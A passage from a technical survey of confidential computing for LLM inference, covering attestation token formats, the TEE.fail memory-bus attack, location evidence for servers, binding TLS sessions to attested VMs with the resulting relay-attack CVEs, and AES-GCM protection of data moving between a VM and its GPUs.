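Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have proposed a common token format that includes an explicit statement about binding. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines the format for TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Azure. The token has one section for the CPU, one for the VM's operating system and one for each GPU. It can also carry a temporary public key that a model owner can use to encrypt secrets for the VM.

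The claim "ear_all_submods_bound" indicates whether all these components are provably bound to each other, and its value is "true", "false" or "unknown". Under the July 2026 draft, a relying party should release secrets only when the verifier has established that every component is both bound and trusted. In the running example, a server with seven good GPUs and one doubtful one would not receive the key to the weights. The relying party therefore has to treat "unknown" as "false", and also a missing claim, since the draft makes the claim optional.

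The rule is sensible for a model that spreads its computation over all eight GPUs, since each handles data derived from the prompt. Yet the draft does not explain how a verifier should establish the binding. One verifier might write "true" because it recognised the VM's measured software, another because it recomputed a hash like *G*, and a poorly designed one because the nonces matched. Future hardware could offer another basis, since TDISP lets the CPU take part in admitting the GPU. A relying party that reads only the claim cannot distinguish these cases. It must also know the verifier's method or have the raw evidence, which the token can include.

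In the draft's sample token, the binding claim is "true", but the GPU's nonce matches no other value in the token, and nothing indicates what the VM's report data represents. The overall status is "affirming" even though the CPU's status is "OutOfDate" and the verifier found no reference values for the GPU's fuses and some of its firmware. The sample is clearly an illustration, as it identifies the same GPU as a Hopper chip in one field and a Blackwell chip in another. Still, it shows that a token can be "affirming" overall despite much that a cautious model owner would reject. The owner should set conditions on the individual components as well as on the overall status.

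A GPU can answer attestation requests from outside the VM, for example when an operator monitors its fleet. Another claim in the draft's token records the purpose of each GPU appraisal, so a relying party can reject a result borrowed from fleet monitoring. This does not exclude a report from a GPU that is serving another confidential VM, because that report has the right purpose.

The format is unsettled. An editor's note in the July text leaves open how to combine the individual statuses into an overall status. The Internet Engineering Task Force listed the May version by Kostal and colleagues as an individual draft, so no working group had adopted it. The draft also assumes that GPUs do not exchange confidential data over NVLink, but the GPUs in the running example must do so.

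### When the CPU's signature is false

All these methods assume that a valid CPU quote comes from a real confidential VM. *TEE.fail*, published by Chuang, Seto and colleagues in October 2025, showed that someone with physical access to a server can break that assumption. They built a device that sits between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory modules and records the traffic. The equipment, mostly second-hand, cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

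The recorded data was encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same content at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Chuang and colleagues used these repetitions to recover an Intel Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies a machine's attestation keys. The machine had the status "UpToDate", so a verifier with the strictest version policy would have accepted it. With the stolen key, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign quotes containing any measurements and report data they chose.

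They then attacked GPU attestation in dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX VMs. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one for hosting notebooks and one that served as a front end to a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while the workloads ran with no hardware protection.

Chuang and colleagues used a genuine GPU report and did not need to extract the GPU's key. Their attack made it unsafe to assume that certain measured software had checked the GPU, because a forged CPU quote can contain the measurement of software that never ran. The construction with *n*ᵢ, *G* and *D* would not have prevented this, because its inputs are public and its security depends on the CPU's signature. A token with a binding claim would fail for the same reason if the verifier based the claim on the quote.

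AMD processors are affected too. Zen 5 servers have a feature that hides a VM's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it does not hide the encrypted data on the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM on such a server. This result is narrower than their result for Intel, where they obtained the key used for attestation itself.

AMD confirms the attack in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and states that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Rezabek and colleagues report that Intel took the same position in its security announcement. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption of existing CPUs.

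The manufacturers' position matches their published threat models, which leave physical security to the data centre operator, but many users adopt confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator. The problem is worst in networks that admit any machine with a valid attestation, where the operator may be an anonymous person with a server at home. At a large cloud provider, an attacker would first need an insider with access to the machine. The signature on the quote is the same in both cases, so the client needs other evidence of where the server is.

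### Adding evidence of location

An earlier proposal, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), was to tie a VM to its cloud provider through an identifier unique to each Intel CPU. Rezabek and colleagues developed the idea into a full protocol, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which adds the server's TPM as a second source of trust. The provider certifies the TPM in each of its servers. In the stricter version, for a server whose host software the client does not trust, the protocol works as follows:

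1. As the server boots, it records hashes of the host software in the TPM. These cover the hypervisor and a virtual TPM that serves the VM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those hashes have their approved values. The physical TPM signs a statement about this key.
3. The confidential VM puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key into its own attestation report.
4. The client checks the CPU quote, the virtual TPM's quote, the key hash that connects them and the provider's certificate. It also compares the boot measurements in the two quotes.

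If a host relays requests to a TPM on another machine, that machine's virtual TPM has a different key, so the hash in the VM's report does not match. If the host alters the hypervisor or the virtual TPM, the signing key stops working. When a server's provider also runs the host software, a simpler version uses the provider's virtual TPM but requires more trust in the provider.

Rezabek and colleagues timed each component over 500 runs. A quote took about 0.3 seconds from a virtual TPM and 0.55 seconds from a physical one, and comparing the measurements took 0.2 seconds. A TDX quote took 0.05 seconds on a Google Cloud VM, and they put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds. But on their own bare-metal server, a TDX quote took 1.1 seconds, which would bring the total to about 1.6 seconds with a virtual TPM. Either delay is acceptable if it occurs once per connection rather than once per prompt. The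 server can also produce the two quotes in parallel.

Availability is a bigger obstacle than speed. Of the major clouds surveyed, only Google Cloud offered what both versions of the protocol need. The design also relies on TDX's runtime registers, so it does not yet work with SEV-SNP.

The protocol comes with a formal proof that an accepted VM and its TPM are on the same physical platform. But the proof assumes that nobody can forge a CPU's signature, and the thief in *TEE.fail* can. The thief could rent a genuine cloud server, obtain its TPM evidence and put the matching key hash into a forged quote. Comparing boot measurements would not expose the forgery, because two machines with the same software have the same measurements, as Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge. The client would have to notice that the quote identifies a CPU from a different server than the TPM. Intel's certificate for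 the stolen key still identifies the machine it came from, so a list of the provider's CPUs would reveal the mismatch.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements provide such a list in a simpler form. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach compare the two designs. Under Intel's scheme, the provider signs a statement that a platform identity belongs to its inventory. The CPU's quote automatically contains the platform's identity, and the client checks that it matches the one in the signed statement.

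| | DCEA | Platform Ownership Endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider certifies | The TPM in each server | The identity of each CPU platform |
| Evidence about the hypervisor | Yes, in the stricter version | None |
| Integration effort | Higher | Lower |
| Trust that remains | Physical security and correct TPM certificates | Physical security and an accurate inventory |

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach think the endorsements may be enough in ordinary clouds, where one company owns the hardware and runs the host software. DCEA is more useful when the hardware owner and the host operator are separate parties that distrust each other. For the running example on a large cloud, the endorsements look like the better starting point, because they address the stolen key directly and take little extra work. Both Intel's sample token and the draft profile already have a field for the platform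 identity. The model's owner could accept only the two servers' platform identities and the sixteen GPUs' device identities.

Both designs rely on the provider to guard its machines, on the assumption that it would lose more in reputation than it could gain from a physical attack. They also depend on up-to-date records. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe a dishonest data centre operator who removes an endorsed server from the building. The server can keep producing valid proofs until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its inventory. An insider who extracted the certification key during a brief visit might be able to leave the server in its rack and sign false quotes elsewhere under its endorsed identity. Short-lived endorsements would not stop this, because the provider would keep renewing them for a server that had never left. To stop it, Intel would have to learn of the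 theft and revoke the key's certificate.

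## Tying the user's encrypted connection to the attested VM

A client can check every report from the first server, confirm that the GPUs belong to the confidential VM, and still send its prompt to the wrong machine. If the client's encryption ends at a load balancer in front of the server, the load balancer can pass the client's nonce to the VM, return the genuine evidence, and read the prompt. A hostile machine elsewhere on the network could do the same. Every check succeeds because the evidence describes the VM, but the keys that protect the prompt belong to another machine.

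### Where the encryption ends

Web services encrypt their traffic with TLS. In TLS 1.3, the current version, a connection begins with a handshake in which the client and server exchange temporary public values and compute the same shared secret from them. The server also sends a certificate, which contains a separate public key, and signs the handshake with the matching private key. The signature shows that the certificate's owner took part in the exchange. Both sides then use the shared secret to derive the keys that encrypt the data.

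Whoever completes the TLS handshake with the client holds the session keys. Operators like to complete it ("terminate TLS") at a load balancer, which can then choose a suitable server for each request. The certificate shows only that the load balancer belongs to the service's domain, which doesn't help a user who distrusts the service's operator.

The operator can instead have the load balancer forward the encrypted bytes without decrypting them, so that TLS ends inside the VM. Another option is to encrypt the prompt a second time, inside the TLS connection, with a key that only the VM can use. A draft submitted to the IETF suggests a compromise for proxies that cooperate. The proxy takes part in the first handshake, and the two endpoints then replace the keys in a step tied to attestation, so the proxy loses access before any application data is sent.

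All of these need the CPU quote to contain a public key or some other value from the connection. The construction for binding GPU reports already reserved half of the report data field for the hash of such a key, H(*pk*). Designs differ in how they use the key and what else they hash with it.

### A TLS key inside the quote

The simplest design uses the VM's key as the TLS certificate key. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe how it worked in their own product, Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on confidential data:

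1. The client generates a 64-byte nonce and sends it in the opening message of the handshake.
2. The VM generates a new signing key pair for this connection.
3. The VM computes SHA3-512(*pk* ‖ *n*) from the public key and the nonce, places the result in the report data field, and requests a quote.
4. The VM creates a certificate for *pk*, embeds the quote in it, and sends it as its TLS certificate.
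5. The client checks the quote and recomputes the hash. TLS itself checks that the server can sign with the private key.

A load balancer that forwards this certificate cannot produce the signature in step 5. If it substitutes its own certificate, the hash no longer matches.

The design depends heavily on custom code. An ordinary TLS library would reject a self-signed certificate, so Cocos AI switched off the library's certificate check and relied on its own. Miladinovic and colleagues acknowledged that any bug in the replacement could leave the connection unverified. In August 2026, Cocos AI published an advisory for such a bug. On AMD machines, the client could accept evidence with empty or missing report data. Nothing would then tie the quote to the key, so an attacker could present a quote from any VM with the right measurements.

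### A session value inside the quote

Attestation can also wait until the handshake is over. TLS has a function called an exporter, which lets both ends derive an extra value from the secrets of their session. Two different sessions give different values. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, explain how Cocos AI has used an exporter since version 0.9.0:

1. The client and the VM complete a normal TLS 1.3 handshake. The client does not send any confidential data yet.
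2. The client sends a nonce over the new connection.
3. The VM computes *e* = Exporter(label, *n*) and requests a quote with H(*pk* ‖ *e*) in the report data field.
4. The VM returns the quote over the same connection.
5. The client computes *e* from its own copy of the session secrets and compares the hashes. If they match, it sends the prompt.

A load balancer that terminates TLS has one session with the client and another with the VM. The VM's quote contains the exporter value of the second session, but the client compares it with the value from the first, so the check fails.

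This approach adds an extra exchange of messages, and the client must wait to send data until it has verified the server. The TLS connection is already open after step 1, so an application that starts sending immediately would give its data to an unverified server.

### Encrypting the prompt to an attested key

Both TLS designs need a new quote for every connection, and in both the client's TLS session has to end inside the VM. *OpenPcc* avoids these requirements by encrypting the prompt itself. The outer connection can then end at an untrusted gateway. The protocol runs as follows:

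1. At startup, the inference node (the confidential VM that runs the model) generates a key pair for Diffie-Hellman key agreement on the P-384 elliptic curve. The private key stays in the VM.
2. When a token is needed, Intel's client software in the VM gathers the TDX quote and the GPU report and sends them to Intel Trust Authority. The report data field contains SHA-512(*n*ᵥ ‖ *pk*), where *n*ᵥ is a nonce from Intel's service and *pk* is the node's public key.
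3. Intel's service returns a signed composite token. The gateway caches the token and gives it to clients together with *pk*.
4. The client checks the token's signature, its claims and the key binding.
5. The client generates its own key pair, combines its private key with *pk* to get a shared secret, and derives a 256-bit session key from it.
6. The client encrypts the prompt with AES-GCM and a new random value for each request. It sends the ciphertext with its own public key and, in plaintext, the identifier of the chosen node.
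7. The gateway forwards the request. The node derives the same session key, decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer. It wipes the prompt and the KV cache before the answer leaves.

To verify the signature, the client downloads Intel's public signing keys from the address in the token's header. The client has to check that this address belongs to Intel, for the same reason that a verifier supplies its own root certificate.

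The claims check covers the token's validity period, the CPU's version status, the debug flag and MRTD. For the GPU, the client requires an H100 with secure boot on, the debug interface off and matching measurements.

To check the key binding, the client hashes the nonce and *pk* itself and compares the result with the report data in the token. *OpenPcc* describes Intel's service as computing this hash, but the binding holds only if the hash is already in the report data field when the CPU signs the quote. If the service added the hash to the token afterwards, the operator could submit any key.

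The three designs compare as follows:

| | TLS key in the quote | Session value in the quote | Prompt encrypted to an attested key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the client's TLS connection may end | Only in the VM | Only in the VM | Anywhere |
| What the report data commits to | Signing key and client's nonce | Signing key and session value | Encryption key and verifier's nonce |
| When the VM needs a new quote | Every connection | Every connection | Every token lifetime |
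| What the gateway can read | Nothing inside TLS | Nothing inside TLS | Routing data, but not the prompt |
| Effect of a stolen private key | Thief can impersonate the VM | Not enough by itself | Thief can read prompts encrypted to that key |

Encrypting the prompt suits a large service best, because many clients can share one token and the operator keeps its gateway. But it restricts routing. In the running example, each of the two servers has its own key, so the client must know which server will handle the prompt before encrypting it. The gateway can't move an encrypted prompt to the other server when the first is busy.

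### Gaps in the prototype

The prototype's client checks MRTD but none of the runtime registers. Since MRTD usually covers only the virtual firmware, an operator could start the approved firmware with a different kernel or serving program, pass all three checks, and let that program copy the private key. In the design *OpenPcc* proposes, clients would compare measurements of the whole software image with a public log. That log does not exist yet, and the prototype boots a Debian image whose build is not reproducible.

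The published protocol also has no sequence number and does not link an answer to its prompt. The node encrypts all answers in a session with the same key. A hostile gateway could apparently store the answer to one prompt and return it for a later one, and the client would decrypt it without an error. This would break freshness, which counters protect on the GPU link. Including a request number in the data that AES-GCM authenticates would fix this.

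Finally, the prototype reveals the user's network address to the gateway. The design calls for an independent relay to hide the address, like the one in Apple's service, but the prototype does not include one.

### What the measurements cover

*OpenPcc* ran everything on one TDX server with a fifth-generation Intel Xeon, 256 GiB of memory and one H100 with 80 GB. The inference node was a confidential VM running Llama-3 8B. The gateway and the client ran in two other VMs on the same server, so the results don't include the network delay between a user and a data centre.

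Attestation took 3,305 ms the first time and 2,032 ms when warm, including the quote, the GPU report and the calls to Intel's and NVIDIA's online services. The client's three checks took 1.53 ms. Encrypting 64 KiB took about 11 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

Sharing the token spreads the two-second cost over many requests. If *N* requests use one token, the average cost per request in milliseconds is

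*c*(*N*) = 2,032 / *N* + 1.53.

| Requests per token | Average cost per request |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,034 ms |
| 41 | 51 ms |
| 100 | 21.9 ms |
| 206 | 11.4 ms |
| 1,000 | 3.6 ms |

The rows for 41 and 206 requests are based on the measured speed of a single stream, 88 tokens per second. At 128 tokens per answer, one stream completes about 41 requests in a minute and 206 in five minutes. For the five-minute case, *OpenPcc* reports an attestation overhead of under 11 ms per request, slightly less than its own formula gives. On a busy server, with 64 prompts in a batch and 1,024 tokens per prompt, each stream still produced about 26 tokens per second. At that rate, the server would complete roughly 3,900 requests in five minutes, reducing the overhead to about half a millisecond per request.

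The delay behind these averages is uneven. The client whose request arrives when the token has expired waits two seconds or more, while the others have almost no delay. The gateway could prevent the long wait by fetching a new token shortly before the old one expires.

*OpenPcc* measured end-to-end overhead across 16 combinations of prompt length, from 32 to 1,024 tokens, and batch size, from 1 to 64. The baseline used the same gateway and serving software with both TDX and GPU confidential mode switched off. The median overhead was 6.73% on the time to the first token and 3.78% on decoding speed, the rate at which later tokens arrive. Both figures include overhead from the protected hardware as well as the protocol.

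The overhead on the first token was below 10% in 11 of the 16 combinations. It peaked at 28.9% for a single 32-token prompt and fell below 1% for the largest batch of long prompts. *OpenPcc* attributes the 28.9% mainly to the attestation call on the first request, but each figure is the median of 50 requests after 10 warm-up requests, so one slow call would hardly change it. Small fixed costs in every request, such as encrypted transfers to the GPU, are a more likely cause, because they take up a larger share of the time when the GPU has little to compute.

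The results do not show how a 70-billion-parameter model would behave. *OpenPcc* leaves open how its token should describe a model that runs on several GPUs. Attestation would probably take longer with eight GPUs than with one, but sharing the token would spread out that extra time too.

### Five minutes with one token

Intel's tokens expire after 300 seconds, and the gateway does not use them after that. The nonce in the token comes from Intel's service rather than from the client. A client therefore can't prove that the node produced the evidence after the client connected, and has to rely on Intel's timestamp and its own clock.

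A token that is still valid after the server restarts is of little use to the operator, because the old VM's private key existed only in its memory and is lost in the restart. Suppose the operator restarts the server with altered software one minute after the node obtained a token. The token remains valid for another four minutes, but the altered VM cannot decrypt prompts that clients encrypt to the old key.

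The five-minute window does matter for changes that leave the VM running. If Intel or NVIDIA revokes a certificate, or the VM starts using a different GPU, clients would continue to accept the earlier result until the token expires. Even a new token may not reveal that an attacker has broken into the running software, because most measurements date from startup. Attesting for every prompt would add two seconds each time and would still miss such an attack. Five minutes seems a reasonable compromise for ordinary use, though a client with especially sensitive data could insist on a quote that contains a nonce the client supplied.

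Token expiry does not protect against a stolen private key, because the node keeps the same key for as long as it runs and each new token certifies the key the thief already has. The thief could also decrypt earlier prompts recorded from the network, because each was sent with the client's public key. *OpenPcc* acknowledges that the exposure lasts until the VM restarts.

The node could shorten it with almost no overhead by generating a new key pair for every token. Each token already requires a new quote, and the node could delete the old private key once the old token has expired and the remaining requests have finished.

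### Seven bindings and a formal analysis

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden has led a formal analysis of designs that send evidence during the TLS handshake. The analysis used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks under the assumption that the cryptography itself is unbreakable. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko et al., 2026) summarizes the results and the security advisories that followed.

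The property they wanted to prove is that evidence belongs to one session. In the notation of Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, it reads:

for all *ev*, *x*, *y*: Client(*ev*, *x*) ∧ Server(*ev*, *y*) → *x* = *y*.

If the client accepts evidence *ev* in a session with secret *x*, and the VM issued that evidence in a session with secret *y*, then the two secrets are the same. If they can differ, an attacker can relay evidence from one session to another.

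TLS derives several secrets in turn, so the property has three levels. Level 1 concerns the shared secret from the key exchange, level 2 the client's key for the rest of the handshake, and level 3 the client's key for application data. Each level implies those below it. A user needs level 3, because the client encrypts the prompt with the application data key.

The analysis covered seven choices for the contents of the report data field. The results below come from the 5 September 2026 version by Sardar and colleagues, with one update on Meta from a later version.

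| Contents of the report data field | Where it appears | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's original specification | None |
| Client's attestation nonce | No known system | None |
| Early exporter, a value derived from the client's opening message | No known system | 1 |
| Server's public key | No known system | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No known system | 1 |
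| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI up to 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification | None |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An early IETF draft | 1 |

None of the seven prevented relay attacks. Sardar and colleagues also proposed changing the message in which the server signs the handshake. This change reaches level 2, but they doubt that any design can reach level 3 within the handshake without further assumptions. The VM sends its evidence before the application key exists, so the evidence cannot commit to that key.

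The relay attack affects Meta's Private Processing, which SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies as part of WhatsApp. The security company Trail of Bits had audited Private Processing without finding the attack. According to Miladinovic and colleagues, that audit used no formal methods.

### What the attacker must already hold

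The flaw in Cocos AI received the identifier CVE-2026-33697. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, it affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel machines. To exploit it, an attacker needs three things:

- the private half of the TLS key that the quote commits to, which should never leave the VM;
- a position on the network from which to intercept the client's connection;
- access to a genuine VM that will produce the evidence.

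With these, the attacker forwards the client's nonce to the VM, receives the certificate and its quote, and signs the handshake with the stolen key. The client then shares its session keys with the attacker, who did not have to forge a quote or break TLS.

This attack is harder against Cocos AI because the VM generates a new key for every connection and the quote must contain the current client's nonce. The attacker can't reuse a key stolen earlier, and must either obtain the new key while the client is still waiting or predict it. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) reflects this difficulty, rating the attack as highly complex and requiring local access. It gives a severity of 7.5 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and integrity.

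An attacker can learn such a key without breaking the VM's memory encryption. The serving code may leak it through a bug, or the operator's tools may supply it from outside when the VM starts. Weak random numbers can also make it predictable. Sardar and colleagues point to a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while reporting success. They have not shown that this flaw compromised any attested connection.

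An attacker doesn't need a stolen key if the report data contains only the client's nonce. The attacker can send the nonce to a genuine VM and present the resulting evidence with its own TLS key. Sardar lists this attack against Meta's original design. It is much more practical than the attack on Cocos AI, although both designs fail the same formal test.

Binding the quote to a session value protects against a leaked signing key. An attacker with the key can still complete a handshake with the client, but the genuine VM will not issue a quote containing that session's exporter value. The protection fails if the attacker can read the VM's memory continuously, because the session keys are also there, or if the attacker can forge CPU quotes, as *TEE.fail* made possible.

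*OpenPcc* does not appear among the affected systems because it sends no evidence in a TLS handshake. It still depends on one private key, which lasts much longer than the keys in Cocos AI. An attacker who stole it could read prompts until the node restarts. Moving attestation out of the handshake is therefore not enough unless the evidence also commits to a secret specific to each session or the key is short-lived.

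### How implementers responded

The Cocos AI team accepted the findings. Miladinovic and colleagues conceded that their protocol's security rested entirely on keeping the private key inside the VM, but noted that an attacker would first have to defeat the VM's isolation. The team then moved to the exporter design in version 0.9.0. Oina and Miladinovic say this design reaches level 2, which they describe as the state of the art for attestation within the handshake. But their message sequence shows the evidence being sent after the handshake, where Sardar and colleagues believe level 3 is possible.

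Privasys, another confidential computing company, archived two of its implementations on 4 September 2026 and switched to attestation after the handshake. The Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype had been archived since July. On 29 July, Edgeless Systems published an advisory on relay attacks against Contrast, with a severity of 7.4. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's updated design vulnerable.

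Their tally of 14 published entries needs some care. Three entries record the same original flaw in Cocos AI in different databases. The most severe entry, for Contrast, concerns policies that fail to detect substituted software images, which is a separate problem from binding evidence to a connection. They also compare the 7.5 score with lower scores for hardware attacks and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in the field. *TEE.fail* has no score in that comparison only because the manufacturers exclude physical attacks.

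Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, argues that the flaw is in the protocol and leaves the hardware's guarantees intact. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) recommends attesting each VM first, giving a shared secret only to those that pass, and using that secret to authenticate later connections. This works well between machines that one organisation controls, but it still assumes that nobody steals the secret, since anyone who does can impersonate a VM. The secret must also be delivered securely, which again requires a key bound to the VM's evidence.

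*Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) proposes protecting the key with SVSM, a separate and more privileged layer of software inside an AMD confidential VM. This would help against a bug in the serving software, which is much larger and harder to inspect than SVSM.

### Standards for attestation after the handshake

The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is addressing this problem. Its draft *SEAT Use Cases* (2026) requires any solution to provide fresh evidence that is cryptographically bound to the connection. According to Sardar, SEAT is the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter.

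*Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) is the main proposal for attestation after the handshake. It builds on an existing TLS extension that lets either side present another certificate over an open connection, and adds a field for attestation evidence. *Application-Layer Transport for Exported Authenticators and Attestation* (Reddy and Tschofenig, 2026) defines how applications can carry these messages without changes to TLS. Cocos AI based its new design on the main proposal.

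Neither document is a standard. In March, Usama and Tiru (2026) asked the working group to adopt the main proposal, when its formal analysis still needed work. The July version was still an individual draft. In April, Sardar, who is also an author of the proposal, reported no known attacks on attestation performed after the handshake. A lack of known attacks is weaker evidence of security than a completed proof.

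A competing draft keeps attestation within the handshake and adds a way to repeat it later. Four of its five authors also signed the main proposal, so the two sides are less divided than the dispute suggests. The one real advantage of attesting within the handshake is that a client can reject a bad server before the connection opens, and no application can send data too early. Sardar and colleagues reply that most uses need repeated attestation, which requires a post-handshake protocol anyway, so attesting during the handshake only adds complexity. Their argument is convincing for a chat session that stays open for hours. For a connection that carries a single prompt, the extra message exchange takes little time compared with the time the VM needs to produce a quote.

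## Moving data through memory that neither enclave protects

A prompt that reaches the right confidential VM still has to get to the GPU. The VM's private memory and the GPU's protected memory are both enclaves, areas that the host cannot read. Every prompt, generated token and command that moves between them has to pass through ordinary host memory, which the operator can read and change.

### One prompt on its way to the GPU and back

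Take a prompt of 1,000 tokens on the first server of the running example. The serving software stores each token as a four-byte number, so the prompt takes up about 4 KB. Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *PipeLLM*, and Yang, Sonji and Jog, in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, describe how such data travels from a VM to an H100:

1. The serving software calls a copy function of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs.
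2. The CUDA library detects confidential mode and encrypts the numbers with AES-GCM while they are still in the VM's private memory.
3. The library copies the ciphertext and its tag to the bounce buffer, in pages that the VM shares with the host.
4. The GPU's copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe.
5. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the data and writes it to protected GPU memory.

The answer returns by the same route, one token at a time. The copy engine encrypts each new token's ID number and places it in a bounce buffer. The library copies it to private memory, checks the tag and decrypts it. For a batch of 128 prompts, each step returns only about 512 bytes. The serving software then turns the numbers into text and encrypts the text for each client.

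The CPU's memory encryption does not cover shared pages, so AES-GCM is the only protection the data has in the bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid observed the decryption on a B200 by placing a probe on the decryption function of OpenSSL, the open-source library that handles AES-GCM on the CPU side. While the GPU sent 8.25 GiB to the VM, the probe recorded 17,505 calls that decrypted 8.44 GiB. The average call handled about 517 KB, which matches the size of a bounce buffer, so large transfers cross in many separately encrypted pieces.

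### The session keys

The driver and an H100 derive 44 keys for this traffic from their SPDM session. Gu and colleagues group these keys by the GPU engine that uses them.

| GPU engine | Keys | What the keys protect |
|---|---|---|
| GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU | 6 | Commands and replies (2), small memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) |
| SEC2, a security processor | 6 | Signed commands and encrypted data from applications (2), from the driver (2) and for erasing memory (2) |
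| Eight logical copy engines | 32 | Bulk data, with four keys per engine: one in each direction for applications, and one in each direction for the driver |

If the sixteen GPUs in the running example are H100s that each derive a full set, the two servers hold 704 keys. Each direction has its own key, so if the host sends a VM's message back to it, the VM will not accept the message as the GPU's reply.

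Programs reach a copy engine through channels, each of which is a separate queue of work. Channels on the same logical engine share its keys, but every channel keeps its own pair of counters, one for each direction. For message number *i* on a channel, the sender computes

(*c*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ) = AES-GCM(*K*, *N*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ),

where *K* is the key, *m*ᵢ the data, *c*ᵢ the ciphertext and *t*ᵢ the tag. *N*ᵢ is the encryption nonce, which comes from the counter. Unlike an attestation nonce, it may be predictable, but it must never repeat under the same key. According to Tan and colleagues, the VM and the GPU agree on the starting value during initialization, and each adds one after every transfer. The nonce never travels with the data, so the host has no number to alter.

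### A flipped bit, a replay and a swap

Suppose a channel has already carried six messages and the prompt is message 7.

The host could flip one bit of the ciphertext. AES-GCM combines each bit of data with one bit of a secret keystream, so the same bit of the plaintext would flip too. This could change token number 1,000 to 1,001, which stands for a different piece of text. But the tag depends on the whole ciphertext, so the tag the copy engine calculates would no longer match the one sent with the message, and the GPU would reject the message.

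A host could save message 3 and deliver it in place of message 7. The ciphertext and tag are genuine, but they were computed with *N*₃. The copy engine uses *N*₇, finds that the tag does not match, and rejects the message.

If the host swaps messages 7 and 8, the copy engine checks message 8 with *N*₇, and the check fails in the same way. The receiver also detects a deleted message when the next one arrives, because its counter is then one behind.

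All of these attempts produce the same authentication failure, so the error does not reveal what the host did. It does not prove an attack either, since honest software causes the same failure if it encrypts messages in one order and sends them in another.

The counters fix the order within a channel but not between channels. The host can delay one channel while another proceeds, so software has to coordinate the channels with completion signals. Those signals also need protection, which some of them lack.

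### When a nonce repeats

If two messages *m* and *m*′ use the same key and nonce, they also use the same keystream. The keystream then cancels out:

*c* ⊕ *c*′ = *m* ⊕ *m*′,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit. An operator who knows one message can compute the other for as far as the two overlap. Knowing one is not difficult, since the operator can send prompts as an ordinary customer.

The damage to integrity is worse. An AES-GCM tag has the form

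*t* = *g*(*H*, *c*) ⊕ *b*,

where *g* is a public formula, *H* is a secret that depends only on the key, and *b* is a mask that depends on the key and the nonce. When a nonce repeats, the masks cancel out as well, and the attacker can solve the remaining equation for a small number of candidates for *H*. With the right one, the attacker can take any later message, work out its mask from its own tag, and compute a valid tag for an altered ciphertext. The flipped bit would then pass the check. Since channels on a copy engine share keys, one repeated nonce on one channel would expose every channel that uses the same key.

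Channels that share a key must therefore use different nonces even when their counters are equal. The AES-GCM standard allows part of the nonce to identify the sender while the rest counts messages. NVIDIA (2024) describes its nonces as deterministic, non-repeating and 96 bits long, but does not explain how it divides those bits.

When the nonces run out, transfers fail and the VM has to restart. This is safe, whereas starting again from zero would repeat old nonces. NVIDIA lists running out of nonces as a known issue, which suggests that only part of the 96 bits counts messages. A full 96-bit counter would last for quadrillions of years at a million messages per second, while a 32-bit counter would run out after 50 days at 1,000 per second.

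### How long a key can last

AES-GCM has a second limit, which depends on the amount of data. Cryptographers measure it by the attacker's advantage, which is how much better than chance an attacker can distinguish the ciphertext from random bits. For σ blocks of 16 bytes under one key, the standard upper bound is approximately

advantage ≤ σ² / 2¹²⁹.

A key can encrypt about 6.4 petabytes before the attacker's advantage reaches one in four billion (2⁻³²). A copy engine that continuously received 10 GB/s would reach that limit in about a week. The running example stays far below it because each GPU receives about 17.5 GB of weights once and then mostly short messages. The limit matters more for a service that constantly moves models or caches in and out of GPU memory.

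The H100 software that NVIDIA released in February 2024 could not replace keys during a session. NVIDIA warned that an attacker with access to the host could collect ciphertext and try to break the key, and told users to restart the VM when they wanted new keys. Sessions can be long because NVIDIA provides a background program that keeps the driver loaded even when no application is using the GPU.

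NVIDIA has since added support for key rotation in some configurations. Its *Confidential Computing definitions* includes a rotation threshold, expressed as attacker advantage. However, the *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* for a later driver state that rotation does not yet work for a single B200 that uses a bounce buffer. An operator should check the release notes for the exact GPU and mode before relying on key rotation.

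### Six paths between the VM and the GPU

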